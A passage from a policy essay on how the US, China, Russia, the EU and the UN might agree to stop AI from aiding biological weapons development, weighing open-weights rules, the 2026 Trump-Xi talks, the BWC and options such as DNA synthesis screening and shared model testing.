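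People who oppose such a requirement argue that open models let outside researchers inspect them, let hospitals and laboratories keep data on their own computers, and reduce dependence on a few companies. They also ask how much an additional model adds to what is already available. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) made this comparison in 2024, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. The models it considered were much weaker than those of 2026, so its conclusion deserves little weight now. The comparison is still useful because blocking a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is already on thousands of computers. However, a regulator that followed this reasoning strictly would have to relax its standard each time a developer in another country published a more dangerous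 model.

A government could instead require developers to release powerful models in stages, starting with a hosted service so they could watch for misuse before publishing the weights. OpenAI tried something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to produce disinformation. OpenAI published progressively larger versions over nine months. Two researchers at Brown University reproduced the largest version and published their copy in August, about two and a half months before OpenAI released its own.

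## Getting rival governments to agree

A government that blocks a dangerous model gains only a few months if a developer in another country then publishes an equally capable one. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement needs at least those two governments. Their presidents discussed AI at two meetings in the autumn of 2026, but the public accounts cover AI incidents and military decisions and do not appear to mention biological weapons.

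### Washington's public and private positions

President Trump has publicly rejected any slowdown in AI development, while his officials have discussed the dangers of AI with China. On 14 September, two days after Amodei published his plan, Trump called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*. Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that officials from the two countries were holding talks on AI before Chinese President Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September.

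At that summit the two leaders agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange planned for November. By the middle of that month neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

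Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described a wider purpose on 10 November. He expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges would come close to the shared tests that Amodei wants, but they would involve only two countries and set no common standard.

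The administration has also asked American companies for more. On 3 December it met the six companies that had signed the White House accord, and they agreed to publish, by the end of the month, a roadmap for technical controls in areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity. According to the White House statement, quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the aim is to prevent models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", which has more to do with loss of control than with weapons.

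### Beijing's reply and its own worries

In his September essay, Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the United States and the world, and called for continued limits on selling advanced chips to China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Neither reply, as reported by The Korea Times, addressed Amodei's proposal for a narrow agreement on biological weapons.

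China's government has its own fears about AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten the country's political and ideological security and its critical infrastructure. His list, as reported by The Korea Times, is mostly about foreign governments and dissent and does not include pandemics. But in a safety framework published in September 2024, a Chinese national standards committee raised a concern closer to Amodei's, warning that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

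China's commerce ministry described the September talks as the first dialogue on AI under US-China economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials from the two countries had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Because the new talks are part of trade consultations, AI is discussed alongside tariffs and chips, and the arms control specialists who would normally negotiate a pledge on biological weapons have no obvious place in the talks.

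China has long called for a legally binding protocol to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). It blames the United States for blocking one since 2001, though China also had objections to that year's text. China has demanded that the United States explain its biological laboratories abroad, and the United States voices suspicions about Chinese research. Each government would therefore be signing a new ban while publicly doubting that the other complies with the existing one.

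### What the November meeting produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said the next day they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump announced he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" but gave no details or timetable.

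The Chinese account was more cautious. The foreign ministry said the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

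Press reports of the November meeting do not mention biological weapons or any exchange of test methods. Officials may have raised either subject without announcing it, but nothing public shows that the meeting moved a ban forward. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, at about the time the BWC's parties hold their annual meeting in Geneva.

### Russia, Europe and the supporters of a UN process

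Russia's position on AI is the hardest to determine, and James Lewis of CEPA calls its thinking unclear. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way meeting in Shenzhen and agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. In the BWC, Russia has alternated between demanding a binding protocol and obstructing the meetings that might lead to one.

But Russia has asked for something like Amodei's ban before. In 2016 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, proposed a convention against chemical terrorism, which Russia soon extended to biological terrorism. The United States and others doubted that it was needed, since existing treaties and Resolution 1540 already covered such acts, and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva never began negotiating it. Western governments could revive the proposal and add AI to it, but they would have to answer their own earlier objection.

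The European Union has gone furthest in writing the duty into law. In a code of practice published in July 2025 to accompany its AI Act, the EU asks developers of the most powerful models to assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Three of these match the tests Amodei wants. Any company that sells a covered model in Europe, including a Chinese one, falls under the Act, so the EU could influence testing in China without a treaty, though it cannot reach a government's secret project that way.

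Many developing countries would prefer to negotiate at the UN, where they have a vote. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Xi has courted these governments with proposals for a global governance framework and China's open-source models. Many of them most want access to the technology. The same demand has held up talks on transfer controls under the Biological Weapons Convention for decades, and a UN negotiation over biological AI tools would probably reopen that argument.

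### Why a ban may be within reach

The best precedent is a single sentence. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments put it in their written accounts. China had suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States four months earlier, over American arms sales to Taiwan, so the two sides managed to agree on one principle while their formal negotiations were frozen. A sentence on biology could be as short:

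> *Illustrative sentence:* The two leaders affirmed that neither country will use AI to develop biological weapons and that both will act to stop others from doing so.

The first half would not require either government to give up anything it admits to having, since both have already renounced biological weapons. The second half is more substantive because it would commit both governments to act against private groups.

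Both governments have reasons to fear such groups. A pandemic would spread in both countries despite their rivalry, and analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) named terrorist attacks aided by AI as a danger to both. Anthropic and Google have each reported misuse of their models that could support weapons work. In Google's case, one user tried to produce a guide to developing a biological weapon, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*.

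In 2021, scholars from Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, together with the InterAcademy Partnership, completed guidelines for scientists' codes of conduct. China had been working on such codes within the BWC. The guidelines are not binding, but they show that Chinese and American experts can agree on biosecurity even when relations between their governments are bad.

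A pledge that demands little is easy to sign, so signing it is weak evidence of a government's intentions. The Soviet Union joined the BWC while expanding its biological weapons programme. In 2015 Xi and President Obama promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The 2024 sentence may have held only because no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war. A government that ran a biological weapons programme, however, would gain from breaking its word.

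### Lewis's three conditions

Before the September 2026 summit, Lewis described what he thinks an AI agreement would require. Some of his pessimism therefore needs to be checked against what happened there.

He argues that the parties must share a perception of the threat. American and Soviet leaders already remembered the Second World War, and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 gave them such a perception. AI has caused no comparable scare. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed American companies and some governments, but it killed nobody and had nothing to do with biology. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that people still lack concrete scenarios of how errors in military AI could start or worsen a war. Officials could write such scenarios for biological misuse and work through them together instead of waiting for an attack.

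The parties must also agree that they need to do something about the threat. Lewis thought that China and Russia were unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously, and that Beijing believed it could manage those risks without pausing development. The new dialogue is evidence against part of this. More importantly, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons requires no pause, so China could sign it and still believe that a pause is unnecessary. Lewis's condition is a much bigger obstacle to Amodei's speed limit.

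Lewis's remaining condition is a small number of participants. He would not begin at the UN, and he does not want company executives to take part as the equals of governments. On that view, Amodei made his request in the wrong forum. But a two-country format has a drawback for this subject. The BWC has 189 parties, and the other 187 might see a text written by Washington and Beijing as an instruction when it reaches Geneva.

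### Chips, containment and bad faith

Lewis also warns that China may negotiate to hold back American progress. He says that in conventional arms talks it proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Governments could do the same with AI rules. A limit on training computation would mainly restrict American companies, which have more chips, while a rule against publishing model weights would mainly restrict Chinese ones. Each government could sincerely describe the rule it preferred as a safety measure.

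The Chinese, in turn, suspect that American talk of safety is meant to contain China. Amodei's essay gives that suspicion some basis, because he openly wants the United States to keep its lead and its chip controls while it negotiates with China. The Korea Times reported that Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington also restricts China's access to computing power. Amodei argues that a wider lead would leave both sides more room to negotiate later. It is hard to see why Beijing would accept an argument that requires it to fall further behind first.

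The dispute over chips in November showed how difficult agreement is. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that chips and export controls remained in dispute when the summit ended.

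Some Americans will therefore suspect that China offers cooperation on safety to win chips. The evidence is circumstantial. An economist quoted by NDTV says China badly wants to stop further controls, and China's commerce ministry places the AI dialogue within the trade talks. But Bessent noted that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 processors, the best they can buy under licence, because China is building its own industry. Trump said on 20 November that he would accept selling China no chips, so he was not offering to trade chips for cooperation on safety.

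A biological agreement could avoid this quarrel more easily than most agreements. Because chip controls do little to hinder work on biological weapons, negotiators could leave chips out without weakening the ban. To do so, they would probably have to take the biological agreement out of the trade talks and give it to the diplomats who handle the BWC.

### How fear could spread the weapons

Nathan Paxton, who directs biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues in its *Trump-Xi Summit* that beliefs about AI could push governments towards biological weapons even if the models give little real help. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who held that leaders act more on their interpretation of ambiguous signals than on objective facts. Leaders tend to assume the worst of a rival, and suspicion in one area spreads to others.

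Paxton argues that China's leaders may conclude that the United States intends to use its superiority, because they hear Americans of both parties call for locking China out of AI and hear that the same technology might end humanity. They may then reconsider whether the United States wants biological weapons. If China prepared defences, Americans could mistake them for an offensive programme, since the research for both looks much the same. Political scientists call this a security dilemma.

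Fear of rival programmes has contributed to past work on biological weapons. Britain and the United States began their programmes during the Second World War partly because they feared a German one, which turned out to be negligible. Ken Alibek, a Soviet official who later defected, wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured American sites in December 1991. That belief had helped to justify his work.

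Paxton offers no evidence that Chinese leaders are reasoning this way now, and writes only that they "may". He also concedes that biological weapons are slow and unpredictable. A government afraid of American AI would more likely invest in its own AI, missiles or cyber weapons. Still, if he is even partly right, an unverifiable pledge has some value as reassurance, and companies that publicise their models' biological capabilities should consider how a foreign defence ministry will read the announcement. Reassurance would work better if the two governments also told each other more about their biodefence programmes, as happened by accident on Alibek's tour.

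### Comparing the first steps

| First step | Cost to governments | What the other side can check | What it could lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Almost none | Nothing | An agreed reading of the BWC at the 2027 review conference |
| Incident channel | A few staff, and some embarrassment | Whether anyone answers, and whether it was told of incidents that later became public | Routine warnings about private groups |
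| Synthesis screening | New laws, and costs for DNA suppliers | Whether suppliers catch agreed test orders | Exchange of refused orders |
| Exchange of test methods | Staff time, and some risk of helping a rival | Whether both institutes get the same result from the same model | Common thresholds |
| Security Council resolution | New duties for every state, and a bargain among five permanent members | National reports | Binding law in countries outside any other agreement |

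A joint statement is the quickest option, and Trump and Xi could issue one in Miami. Its value would depend on whether it named a next step with a date. In September 1992, American, British and Russian officials signed a statement on biological weapons that made a checkable promise to allow visits to one another's sites. The visits began but stopped within a few years, mainly because the parties could not agree on access to Russia's military facilities. The illustrative sentence above would avoid such a collapse only because it promises so little.

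The incident channel already exists on paper, but Washington and Beijing would have to decide whether a biological case counts as an incident. Some cases would be awkward to report. If an American company caught a Chinese scientist misusing its model, a warning to Beijing might help the police stop a criminal, or might tip off the institution that employed the scientist. A channel also works only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

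Screening DNA orders would do the most against private groups, and it works even if the two governments don't trust each other. It is slower because both governments need legislation, and the American bills are unfinished. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times in a comment about farm goods that the two sides may prefer to start with something easy that shows results and builds trust. Screening has some of the same appeal.

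Exchanging test methods would follow most directly from what Bessent described. The two governments could begin with a published model such as Kimi K3, which British and American testers have already examined and Chinese testers can run themselves. The two institutes would each test it and compare results, without sharing secret weights. They should start with cyber tasks or harmless biology, since neither would want to share its questions about dangerous pathogens. Washington would also have to determine whether its export rules allow the exchange.

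A Security Council resolution would reach the most countries. President Bush asked for one against weapons proliferation in September 2003, and the Council adopted Resolution 1540 about seven months later, after the permanent members had spent much of that time bargaining. The United States wanted that resolution, but Trump has since told the APEC summit that it opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. A resolution limited to biological weapons might not count as globalist regulation, but one that required governments to test AI models would.

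Officials could start on screening and the exchange of test methods before any president signs an agreement, because both would still be useful if the diplomacy failed. A Council resolution would be better last, once governments have some experience of which tests and screening rules work, because the Council would impose those rules on countries that had no part in writing them.
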